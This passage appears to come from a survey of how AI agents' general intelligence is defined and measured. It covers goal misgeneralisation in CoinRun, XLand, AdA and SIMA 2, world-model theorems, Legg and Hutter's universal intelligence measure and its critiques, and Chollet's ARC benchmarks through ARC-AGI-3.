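An agent like this may not have a goal at all, and may simply have learned to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing a reward, averaged over many possible rewards, and if it were following a fixed rule, averaged over many possible rules. They say the agent has misgeneralised its goal if the first probability is higher and it earns little reward. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a policy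 was goal-directed when it reliably went to the goal's old location. The probability was about 7% for a policy that had memorised a route and got lost when the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so they could not apply it to CoinRun.

Langosco and colleagues found evidence that their CoinRun agent had no single goal. The agent consisted of a policy and a critic, a component that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The policy, however, simply moved the agent right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, moving away from the place where the critic's estimates were highest. A statement such as "the agent wants to reach the end"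 is therefore a useful summary of the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't identify a goal of the whole network.

### XLand and AdA

DeepMind varied the games themselves rather than the levels of one game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the terrain and the rules. The agents trained in generations, and each generation learned partly by imitating the best agent from the previous one. The later agents could do something useful on nearly all of the tasks that DeepMind had held back for evaluation, and failed completely only on a few that are also impossible for humans.

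XLand's tasks vary far more than CoinRun's levels, and their goals vary too, so a policy tied to one kind of reward would do poorly. But the held-out tasks come from the same space as the training tasks, and DeepMind revised its measure of general capability as the agents improved. The result shows broad competence within XLand, but it doesn't show how the agents would do in a world another team designed.

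Its successor AdA (adaptive agent) had to improve at a task while attempting it. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind gave AdA and human players several tries at each of 30 new tasks written by hand. AdA's network did not change between tries, but it could use its memory of earlier ones. On most tasks both AdA and the humans improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans' did, especially over the first few tries.

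AdA comes much closer to learning after deployment than anything in Procgen, because it could try something, see it fail and do something else. A policy that has to work first time can only use what it learned in training. However, the comparison with humans uses median scores, which can hide tasks on which an agent makes no progress. Also, although the tasks were new to AdA, its designers already knew them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with unexplained rules, is a stricter version of the same test.

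### Agents in generated 3D worlds

Newer agents bring much more knowledge to an unfamiliar world. SIMA 2, which DeepMind built on its language model Gemini, follows instructions in ordinary language in commercial video games and other 3D worlds. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), the agent can complete complex tasks in environments it has never seen, including photorealistic ones made by Genie 3, a model that generates worlds an agent can move around in. It can also improve in a new environment by practising on its own, without human demonstrations there.

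Moving from video games to photorealistic scenes is a larger change than generating a level from a new seed, though it is mainly the places that are new to SIMA 2. The internet data used to train it includes descriptions and pictures of houses, trees and tools, so its success owes something to that data as well as to its training in games. SIMA 2 also has a short memory, because it can process only a limited amount of recent history and still respond quickly. This restricts it to tasks that do not require remembering much of what happened earlier. The developers hope this work will lead to controlling physical robots, but the evidence for generalisation is so far limited to simulated worlds.

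### What a competent agent must know

An agent that copes with all these demands might be expected to have some internal picture of how its world works. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that can achieve many goals in one environment has a "world model", meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

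The environment in the theorem has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal, and chooses actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as visiting the kitchen and then the hall, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best any policy could achieve.

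Given such an agent, one can work out an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P just by setting it goals and watching what it does. The error is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

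The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot gets over a certain doorsill on 70% of its attempts. It wins the bet if it turns left now and then succeeds on at most k of its next 100 attempts, or if it turns right now and then succeeds on more than k. Turning right is clearly better when k is 50, and turning left is clearly better when k is 90. A competent robot will switch from right to left when k is about 70, so an observer who sees only its first turns can infer the probability.

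Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not have a model. It has to know which action is best, but its choices reveal nothing definite about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they relaxed the theorem's strict requirement. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate in the formula.

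They conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, that is, no way of training them that avoids learning how the world works. This is true in the modest sense that the agent's policy must contain this information. The agent need not consult it or use it to plan, and a limited agent need not know about very rare events. The conclusion also depends heavily on the requirement that the agent be competent. An agent that makes good bets about how often an action will succeed has already shown that it has a good idea of the odds, and few practical tasks require anything like this.

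Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the restrictions. The result still holds if the agent cannot see the whole state. It also holds if the agent acts partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. For agents that don't act at random, competence at choosing between two sequences is enough.

Oddly, the extension to hidden states implies that a competent agent's policy must contain the probabilities of moving between states even if every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. The proof also does not penalise the agent for taking longer. After its first move, the agent can wander at random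 until it meets the goal's conditions, and Cifuentes warns that the result might not hold if speed mattered.

Richens and colleagues suggest that theories in which abilities such as reasoning about others arose because social life demanded them may be unnecessary. Simple navigation by a single agent already requires a world model, which could support such abilities. The theorem makes a non-social origin possible, but it cannot settle the historical question of which pressures shaped human minds.

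The theorem's main limitation for unseen levels is that it concerns new goals in a familiar environment, whereas CoinRun has one goal in many environments. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work on causal models to argue that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, a robot may predict perfectly that a light turns green whenever a door unlocks, without knowing which controls the other. It can reach every room in its own building without this knowledge, but needs it in a building where the light is broken.

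## Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Every test on unseen levels depends on someone choosing which levels, games or worlds to include. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid that choice by including every environment that a computer could simulate. They had distilled about seventy definitions of intelligence into an informal one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then turned into a formula phrase by phrase.

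### From the phrase to the formula

An examiner can tell a human what the goal is, but can't assume that an arbitrary machine understands language. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) compare the problem to training an animal, where the trainer rewards the right behaviour with treats and leaves the animal to work out what earned them. Legg and Hutter therefore express every goal as reward, which an environment might give for winning a game or solving a puzzle.

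Any measure that adds up rewards has to set how much later ones count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. Another explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and earns 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps the first agent is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second is ahead by 936 to 900. The usual solution is a discount rate, which shrinks a reward for every step of delay. At a rate of 0.95 an agent plans only about 20 steps ahead, and any fixed rate makes an agent too short-sighted for some task. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, instead admit only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1. The agent's expected total, V, then lies between 0 and 1.

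Legg and Hutter interpret "a wide range of environments" as all computable environments. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward from what has happened so far. Computable environments can involve chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. They add that no known physical law is incomputable in this sense, so the set may well include the actual universe.

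There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligent person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Weighting by simplicity makes agents that use the razor do better on average, as Legg and Hutter intend. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to the measure, because the theorem assumes equal weights.

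Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. This length depends on which computer runs the program, so K is defined only relative to a reference machine, a universal computer fixed in advance. Choosing a reference machine is much like choosing a programming language. The environment's weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves it. This weight is also the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit.

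The universal intelligence of an agent π is the weighted sum

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) lies between 0 and 1.

K measures how complex an environment is, which can be quite different from how hard it is. An extremely complex environment might still give full reward whatever the agent does.

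### Simple agents and a perfect one

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems clear in advance. An agent that acts at random does badly in most environments. Deep Blue plays superb chess but is useless elsewhere, and chess has very little weight because it needs a fairly long program. Their third agent keeps a table of the reward that has followed each action after each observation. It takes the best action in the table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It picks up simple regularities in many environments, so it outranks both Deep Blue and the random agent.

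The table learner still misses patterns that span more than one step. In one environment, the only way to earn reward is to alternate between "up" and "down", which an agent that forgets its last action can't learn. In another, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. Only an agent that looks two steps ahead can tell that climbing earns more. Adding a longer memory to the table learner generally raises its Υ, and adding foresight raises it again.

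AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, achieves the highest possible score because it maximises the sum that defines Υ. It first gives each computable environment a probability of 2 to the power −K, then lowers the probability of environments that fit its observations badly. At every step, it considers all possible futures in all the remaining environments and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

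No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest for an environment, one would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of them run for ever. No general method can distinguish these from programs that just need more time (the halting problem). Even if the values of K were known, working through every possible future would be infeasible. Because AIXI is incomputable, an environment that contains a second AIXI need not be in the sum.

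Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, which doesn't also have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity of any kind, although in practice they can check for only a limited number of patterns. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

### Changing the reference machine

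K depends on the reference machine, so Υ does too. Suppose there are only three environments and two agents, with the following invented rewards.

| Environment | K on machine 1 | K on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Complexities of 1, 2 and 3 give weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. On machine 1 the scores are

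A: 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.525

B: 0.4/2 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/8 = 0.500

Machine 2 swaps the complexities of the first and third environments, which gives

A: 0.9/8 + 0.2/4 + 0.2/2 = 0.2625

B: 0.4/8 + 0.8/4 + 0.8/2 = 0.650

Agent A is slightly more intelligent on machine 1 and much less intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

This illustration has three terms, while the full sum has infinitely many. The three weights add up to 7/8, which leaves at most 1/8 for all other environments together. Those environments could overturn A's lead of 0.025 on machine 1, but not B's lead of 0.3875 on machine 2.

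Reference machines can differ in this way for ordinary reasons. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, give the example of two programming languages. A machine like Lisp, which is built around lists, gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while a machine like Prolog gives more weight to environments governed by logical rules.

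K can differ between two machines by only a limited amount. Each machine can run the other's programs through a translator, so K on one machine exceeds K on the other by at most the length of the translator. If the translator is 100 bits long, the difference is negligible relative to the K of an environment whose description takes a million bits, but it can still change the environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, points out that this bound does little to limit the effect of the choice of machine, because most of the weight belongs to environments with small K, where a fixed difference matters most. He calls the formula a "metadefinition" that yields virtually any measure of performance, depending on the machine.

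### Machines that make any behaviour look intelligent

Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of reference machine can matter. They start with any computable policy, even a poor one such as always turning left, and describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has a very short program and receives nearly all of the weight.

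An AIXI built on that machine will keep turning left as long as it expects a reward above 0.01 from doing so, because if it is 99% sure that it is in the punishing environment, its expected reward for doing anything else is at most 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Experience never corrects it, because the punishing environment looks just like a normal one while the agent turns left, and the agent never tries another action to find out whether it would be punished. A program that only predicts sequences avoids this problem because it sees the right answer after every guess, so a bad reference machine leads to only a limited number of extra mistakes.

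On any machine, the AIXI built on that machine has the highest universal intelligence score. The AIXI built on the dogmatic machine earns almost exactly what the always-left policy earns in every environment, so the always-left policy also scores close to the maximum on that machine. An AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

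Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which all agents that act for a fixed number of steps, m, get the same intelligence score. Every program on this machine begins with m bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scramblings are equally likely, so no action is better than any other. They concede that the machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

One could object that nobody would choose machines like these. Legg and Hutter had already suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But researchers have not managed to identify a uniquely natural machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) claims only a partial answer, a restriction on which families of machines could qualify. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*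 (2026), which is about prediction, suggests that everyone could agree on one minimal machine. That would make scores comparable, but the choice would still matter because switching machines, unlike switching from metres to feet, can change which of two agents ranks higher.

Another reply is to accept only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), this is standard practice in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies K. It works well there, but it would leave universal intelligence with no rankings. If agent A does worse than agent B in even one environment, some machine gives that environment nearly all the weight and ranks B higher. So A can rank above B on every machine only if it does at least as well as B in every environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent beats another in this way, because for any two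 agents that behave differently, some environment rewards the first agent's behaviour and another rewards the second's.

Making AIXI explore more would help it escape bad priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. This would help the agent, but the weights in Υ would still come from the reference machine.

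### Tests based on the measure

A useful test may still be possible, provided that reasonable choices of machine lead to roughly the same ranking of realistic agents. Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado published one relevant test, the C-test, in 1998, before the formula. People taking it continue sequences of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). Its designers replaced K with Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length and is therefore computable. Hernández-Orallo reports that people's scores were related to the calculated difficulty of the questions and to their own results on IQ tests. But the C-test only requires prediction, so people taking it don't have to explore or deal with the consequences of earlier moves.

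In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive version, which they called an anytime test because an examiner could stop it at any moment and still have a score, though a longer test would give a more reliable one. They wanted it to suit machines, animals and extraterrestrials, and they tried to deal with several practical faults of the formula, such as the incomputability of K and the very heavy weight on the smallest environments. They also suggested that random behaviour should score zero.

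*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) compares people with AI algorithms on early versions of universal intelligence tests. Legg and Veness write that each environment in the prototypes had only 3, 6 or 9 states, and that the rewards moved among them along a fixed random path. The designers estimated an environment's complexity by compressing its description with gzip, a file-compression program. People did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how good each action is in each state. Since people can do much that this algorithm can't, the result is evidence against the prototypes as measures of intelligence. Legg and Veness suspect that simple random patterns suited the algorithm better than the people.

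Legg and Veness's own test is closer to the formula. They write environments in a slightly modified version of BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and generate the programs at random. Longer programs come up less often, at the rate the theory requires, so there is no need to calculate K or apply weights. An agent's estimated score is just its average over N programs,

(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

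where Rᵢ is the total reward it earns in the i-th program. Because of the halting problem, Legg and Veness discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. They also use trials of a fixed length instead of limiting the total reward, and run each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

Legg and Veness tested six agents, and in trials of 100,000 steps the agents ranked in the order they had expected. From lowest to highest score, these were a random agent, an agent that learns the average reward of each action but ignores its observations, three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation to AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Its score rose consistently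 with more planning effort. A larger model also helped, but the benefit seemed to level off.

The ranking stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols available or the order in which programs output observations and rewards. This is encouraging, but these are small changes to a single machine, and replacing BF with something like Lisp would be a much stronger check. They accept that they have only one data point, but find it somewhat reassuring that BF was the first machine they tried. All the agents that learned were also familiar kinds of reinforcement learner. The experiment suggests that a simple machine can produce a sensible ranking of such agents, which is compatible with Leike and Hutter's later proof that badly chosen machines can produce absurd rankings.

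*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a version of the C-test that uses large language models as its reference.

### Environments that matter to nobody

Legg and Veness found the very short environments they had generated dull, and many of those with about 30 symbols "quite incomprehensible". Few people need a machine that does well in such environments. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, so Legg and Hutter raise the possibility that people have less universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, but they leave the question open. A critic could equally say that a measure on which people might score so low includes the wrong environments.

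The weights make this worse. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, its weight is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so learning to play perfectly would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Complex environments can affect the score collectively because there are so many of them, but hardly any single activity that people care about would make a noticeable difference. Hernández-Orallo objects that easy problems count for more than difficult ones, whereas examiners normally give difficult problems at least as much weight. He explores an alternative in which a task's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest policy that does acceptably well at it, and each level of difficulty can have equal weight. A complex environment in which the agent can succeed by doing nothing would then be an easy task.

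Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to defend the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects this defence. The argument has a gap, because Occam's razor is advice about which explanation to believe, whereas the weights determine how much success in each environment is worth. An engineer can prefer simple explanations of how a hospital works and still care far more about a machine's performance in the hospital than in a simpler environment that nobody will visit.

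One could instead choose a reference machine that resembles the real world. Legg and Veness consider a machine that gives each challenge the same probability it has in reality. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) summarises work by Sunehag and Hutter on how to construct better machines from an initial one by making the most useful programs short. Either approach would make a high score more valuable. But someone would first have to decide which challenges are realistic or which programs are useful, and the formula was supposed to make such decisions unnecessary.

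### Goals that come from outside

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment determines what counts as success. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, argue that this leaves out an important part of intelligence, because general intelligence starts before an agent has a goal, when it works out which problems to take on. They don't think a "universal goal" would help, since anything an agent did to achieve one part of it would work against another part. They also object that the framework assumes a fixed boundary between agent and environment, although in nature such boundaries have to develop.

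Legg and Hutter reply that the intelligence of an agent with no objective would have no observable consequences. An agent with a reward to pursue may still have to set its own intermediate goals. If an environment gives reward only for a finished bridge, the agent must discover that it needs a quarry, a road and a crane, and make each of these a goal. The measure therefore covers the choice of means, including intermediate goals, but not the choice of ultimate ends. An agent that ignored the reward and pursued a project of its own would get a low score, however cleverly it did so.

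Expressing goals as reward also makes a low Υ ambiguous in practice. Legg and Hutter note the same problem in animal experiments, where a subject that fails may have been unable to do the task or may never have realised what the task was.

### Computing cost and Wang's definition

The formula does not account for how much computation an agent uses, so an agent could in principle get a high score by looking up every action in a huge table filled in beforehand. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that a machine could seem intelligent in conversation without being intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how an agent works inside, as long as it succeeds in a wide range of environments.

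Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence shouldn't mention limited resources. They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, there is no need to mention them. And if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. But they regard efficiency as an important aim for engineers, and point out that their measure favours agents that learn quickly from little data.

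Hutter also defined a bounded version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which limits the length of the programs it considers and how long they can run at each step. AIXItl is also vulnerable to bad priors, and Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one that stops it from acting at all. Bounding the agent doesn't change the measure, which still doesn't account for how efficiently an agent uses resources. By contrast, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure that divides by a system's capacity, so a lookup table and a compact algorithm get different scores even if their outputs are identical.

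The AI researcher Pei Wang takes the opposite view on resources. In 1995 he defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". In *A General Theory of Intelligence* he argues that most of the human mind's faculties would never have developed if people had always had enough knowledge and resources. Like Woodrow, he uses "intelligence" only for the ability to acquire skills. In people this ability usually accompanies having skills, but in computers it need not. Researchers who study animal behaviour make a similar distinction when they attribute learned behaviour to intelligence and innate behaviour to instinct.

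Wang would agree with Legg and Hutter that Deep Blue has little intelligence, but they disagree about the giant table. Legg and Hutter consider it highly intelligent if it produces the right actions, whereas Wang considers it skilled but not intelligent, because it never adapts. Legg and Hutter's perfect agent, AIXI, falls outside Wang's definition because it has unlimited computing power. The rat example doesn't refute Wang, because he claims that intelligence consists of coping with limits, not that a smaller brain makes an animal more intelligent. Every real machine has to cope with limits. His definition is less useful for comparing two systems that both adapt, because it does not specify how to score them.

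## Chollet's learning efficiency and the ARC tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), an AI researcher then at Google, defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency and proposed a way to score systems on it. A system's efficiency is how much skill it gains over a range of tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. Chollet also wrote a collection of puzzles to test this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, and two harder versions have followed. By September 2026, AI systems had scored above 90% on all three, though the result on the latest version depends heavily on what the system is allowed to remember between moves.

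### Buying skill

Chollet begins by arguing that developers can easily make a program skilled at a task, either by building in the solution or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. For example, a programmer can write a perfect noughts-and-crosses player by working through every position. OpenAI Five, a program that learned the team video game Dota 2, practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Chollet notes that ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of getting access to it, and that it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. He argues that with unlimited data, even a program that just looks up the nearest stored example could reach any level of skill.

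In people, playing chess well is reasonable evidence of intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and everyone has limited time to learn it. A chess program can have knowledge of the game built in, and its practice isn't limited to a human lifetime. Chollet compares skill to a road network, which reaches only the places already connected, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can build a road to a new town. He concludes that success at a task doesn't by itself demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a wide range of new tasks.

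DQN practised each Atari game for hundreds of times longer than the human tester, so the tester may have been the more efficient learner even in games where DQN scored higher. But the tester also had a lifetime of experience before playing, and anyone measuring efficiency has to decide how to account for it.

### New to whom

Chollet ranks generalisation by how unfamiliar the new cases are. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as new photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that nobody planned for. A robot with this ability could walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before. Chollet thought humans, and possibly some other animals, were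 the only known systems capable of it. Procgen's unseen levels test local generalisation, because the same generator makes both the training levels and the new ones. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalisation" for success on cases that are new to both the system and its developers.

Chollet recommends that a test of human-like intelligence cover only the kinds of problems humans face, whereas Legg and Hutter want to cover every possible environment. His reason is that human intelligence itself seems specialised for those problems. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point left.

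### The formula

In Chollet's formal definition, a system writes a program, called a skill program, for a task it faces. During training, the skill program responds to situations, the task returns feedback, and the system revises the program. The final program must then handle further situations without any more changes.

Chollet measures information by Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter did, but writes it as H instead of K. H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches the required level of skill at a task.

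Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of S that training leaves unexplained. If S′ is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, then

GD = H(S | S′) / H(S).

GD is 0 if the program that best fits the training situations also handles the later ones, and close to 1 if it is almost no help with them.

The prior, P, is the share of S that the system already contains before training:

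P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S).

Experience, E, is the useful new information that the system receives. At each step of training, Chollet measures how much that step's data reduces H(S | system). E is the sum of these reductions, divided by H(S). Data that is irrelevant or already known to the system adds nothing to E.

The intelligence of the system over a scope of tasks is then

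I = average over tasks T of [ w_T · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ],

where w_T is the value placed on reaching the required skill at T. The sum runs over every curriculum C (a possible course of training) that brings the system up to that skill, and p(C) is the curriculum's probability.

Suppose a floor-cleaning program for unfamiliar houses needs 1,000 bits, and the best program for the training houses leaves 400 of them unexplained, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. One robot starts with 100 relevant bits and gains 300 in training, so it scores 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. A second robot starts with 500 relevant bits and gains the same 300, so it scores 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. The two robots clean equally well, but the first is twice as intelligent by this measure because it started with less relevant information.

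The formula shares some of universal intelligence's problems. No program can calculate H in general, and someone has to choose the scope and the weights. The formula also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, which Chollet mentions as other kinds of efficiency one might measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence, which is enough for a test.

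### Core knowledge and a grid puzzle

Nobody can calculate P for a person or a neural network, so Chollet tried to make it equal for both. His puzzles are meant to require only core knowledge, a small set of assumptions that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others attribute to human infants. These include the assumptions that objects hold together, persist and influence one another by contact, and that some objects pursue goals. Chollet also includes simple counting and arithmetic with small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry, distance and the difference between inside and outside. A puzzle that required English or knowledge of traffic lights would favour anyone who already had that knowledge.

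Each ARC puzzle shows usually about three pairs of coloured grids, each with up to 30 rows and columns. A single hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. In one puzzle, the first grid contains an irregular red shape and a small blue square some distance away. In the second grid, the square is in the same place, and the red shape has slid straight towards it and stopped on contact.

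Suppose that in one pair the square occupies columns 8 and 9, and the red shape moves from columns 2 and 3 to columns 6 and 7. This pair alone also fits the rule "move the red shape four columns to the right", but a second pair with different spacing does not. The solver then gets a new first grid and has three tries at drawing the second, which must be right in every cell. Someone who sees the red cells as an object that can move and bump into other objects will probably find the rule within seconds. A program that lacks this idea has to search through a vast number of ways to recolour cells.

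Chollet acknowledged that he had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle in the collection required, and that he had not shown that scores predicted anything else people count as intelligence. He also warned that the 1,000 puzzles might overlap in the ideas behind them, which would make shortcuts possible.

### Versions 1 and 2

The puzzles stayed hard for AI longer than most tests. In 2020, the winner of a contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's contest. One new method was test-time training, in which a network keeps learning from the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. At about the same time, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it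 answers, scored 87.5% on a separate hidden set.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that o3's result was not evidence of general intelligence, because a solver can try huge numbers of combinations of known operations on the puzzles and check each one against the examples. Most problems in the physical world don't allow this, because nobody supplies the operations and a failed attempt may have serious consequences. This is a good objection to the grid puzzles, but it concerns how a system finds the rule, and nearly every earlier program had failed to find it by any method.

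ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that combine several rules. People need about 300 seconds for each one, compared with 30 for a puzzle from the first version. The winning contest entry of 2025 used a small model and solved 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of all three versions, notes that contest winners work under limits on computing resources. Commercial models soon did much better. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on version 1 and 90.4% on version 2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* puts OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above 90% on both and calls its cost per puzzle negligible.

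Some of this skill may have come from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, as Chollet had warned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes how a company can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of these, a private puzzle that resembles the public ones is no longer very new to the model. The Foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not whether it had seen the private puzzles or how much of its score came from practice.

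### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public demonstrations and 110 are private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. At each turn the player may press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. Nothing moves while the player thinks. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim, so the player has to find out what completes a level as well as how to do it.

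The game s5i5 illustrates this. Its screen contains coloured mechanisms of various lengths and separate cells that act as controls. A beginner sees only the grid and must first discover that some cells respond to clicks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes the notes that OpenAI's latest model wrote for itself while playing. Astra had worked out that clicking at (39, 4) shortens the mechanism of colour 9, clicking at (59, 11) lengthens the one of colour 14, and clicking at (49, 18) rotates something. By level 8 it was writing plans such as extending colour 8 to length 3, retracting colour 10 to length 2 and then shortening colour 8 to length 1.

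Later levels build on earlier ones. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first worked out how to get around, then added rules for fighting, and then a model of where the patrols would be. In this run it could write and execute its own programs, one of which compared its predictions with what appeared on the screen.

The designers tried to ensure that no two games were alike. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions joined together. They also aimed to keep the chance of completing a level by random play below 1 in 10,000, but made the opening levels easy enough that random play sometimes succeeds. The private games mostly use mechanics that don't appear in the public ones, because the close resemblance between public and private puzzles was a weakness of the earlier versions.

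### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by the number of actions it needs on first meeting a game. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the previous year's contest, looks forward to this as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, its score for the level is

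(h / a)².

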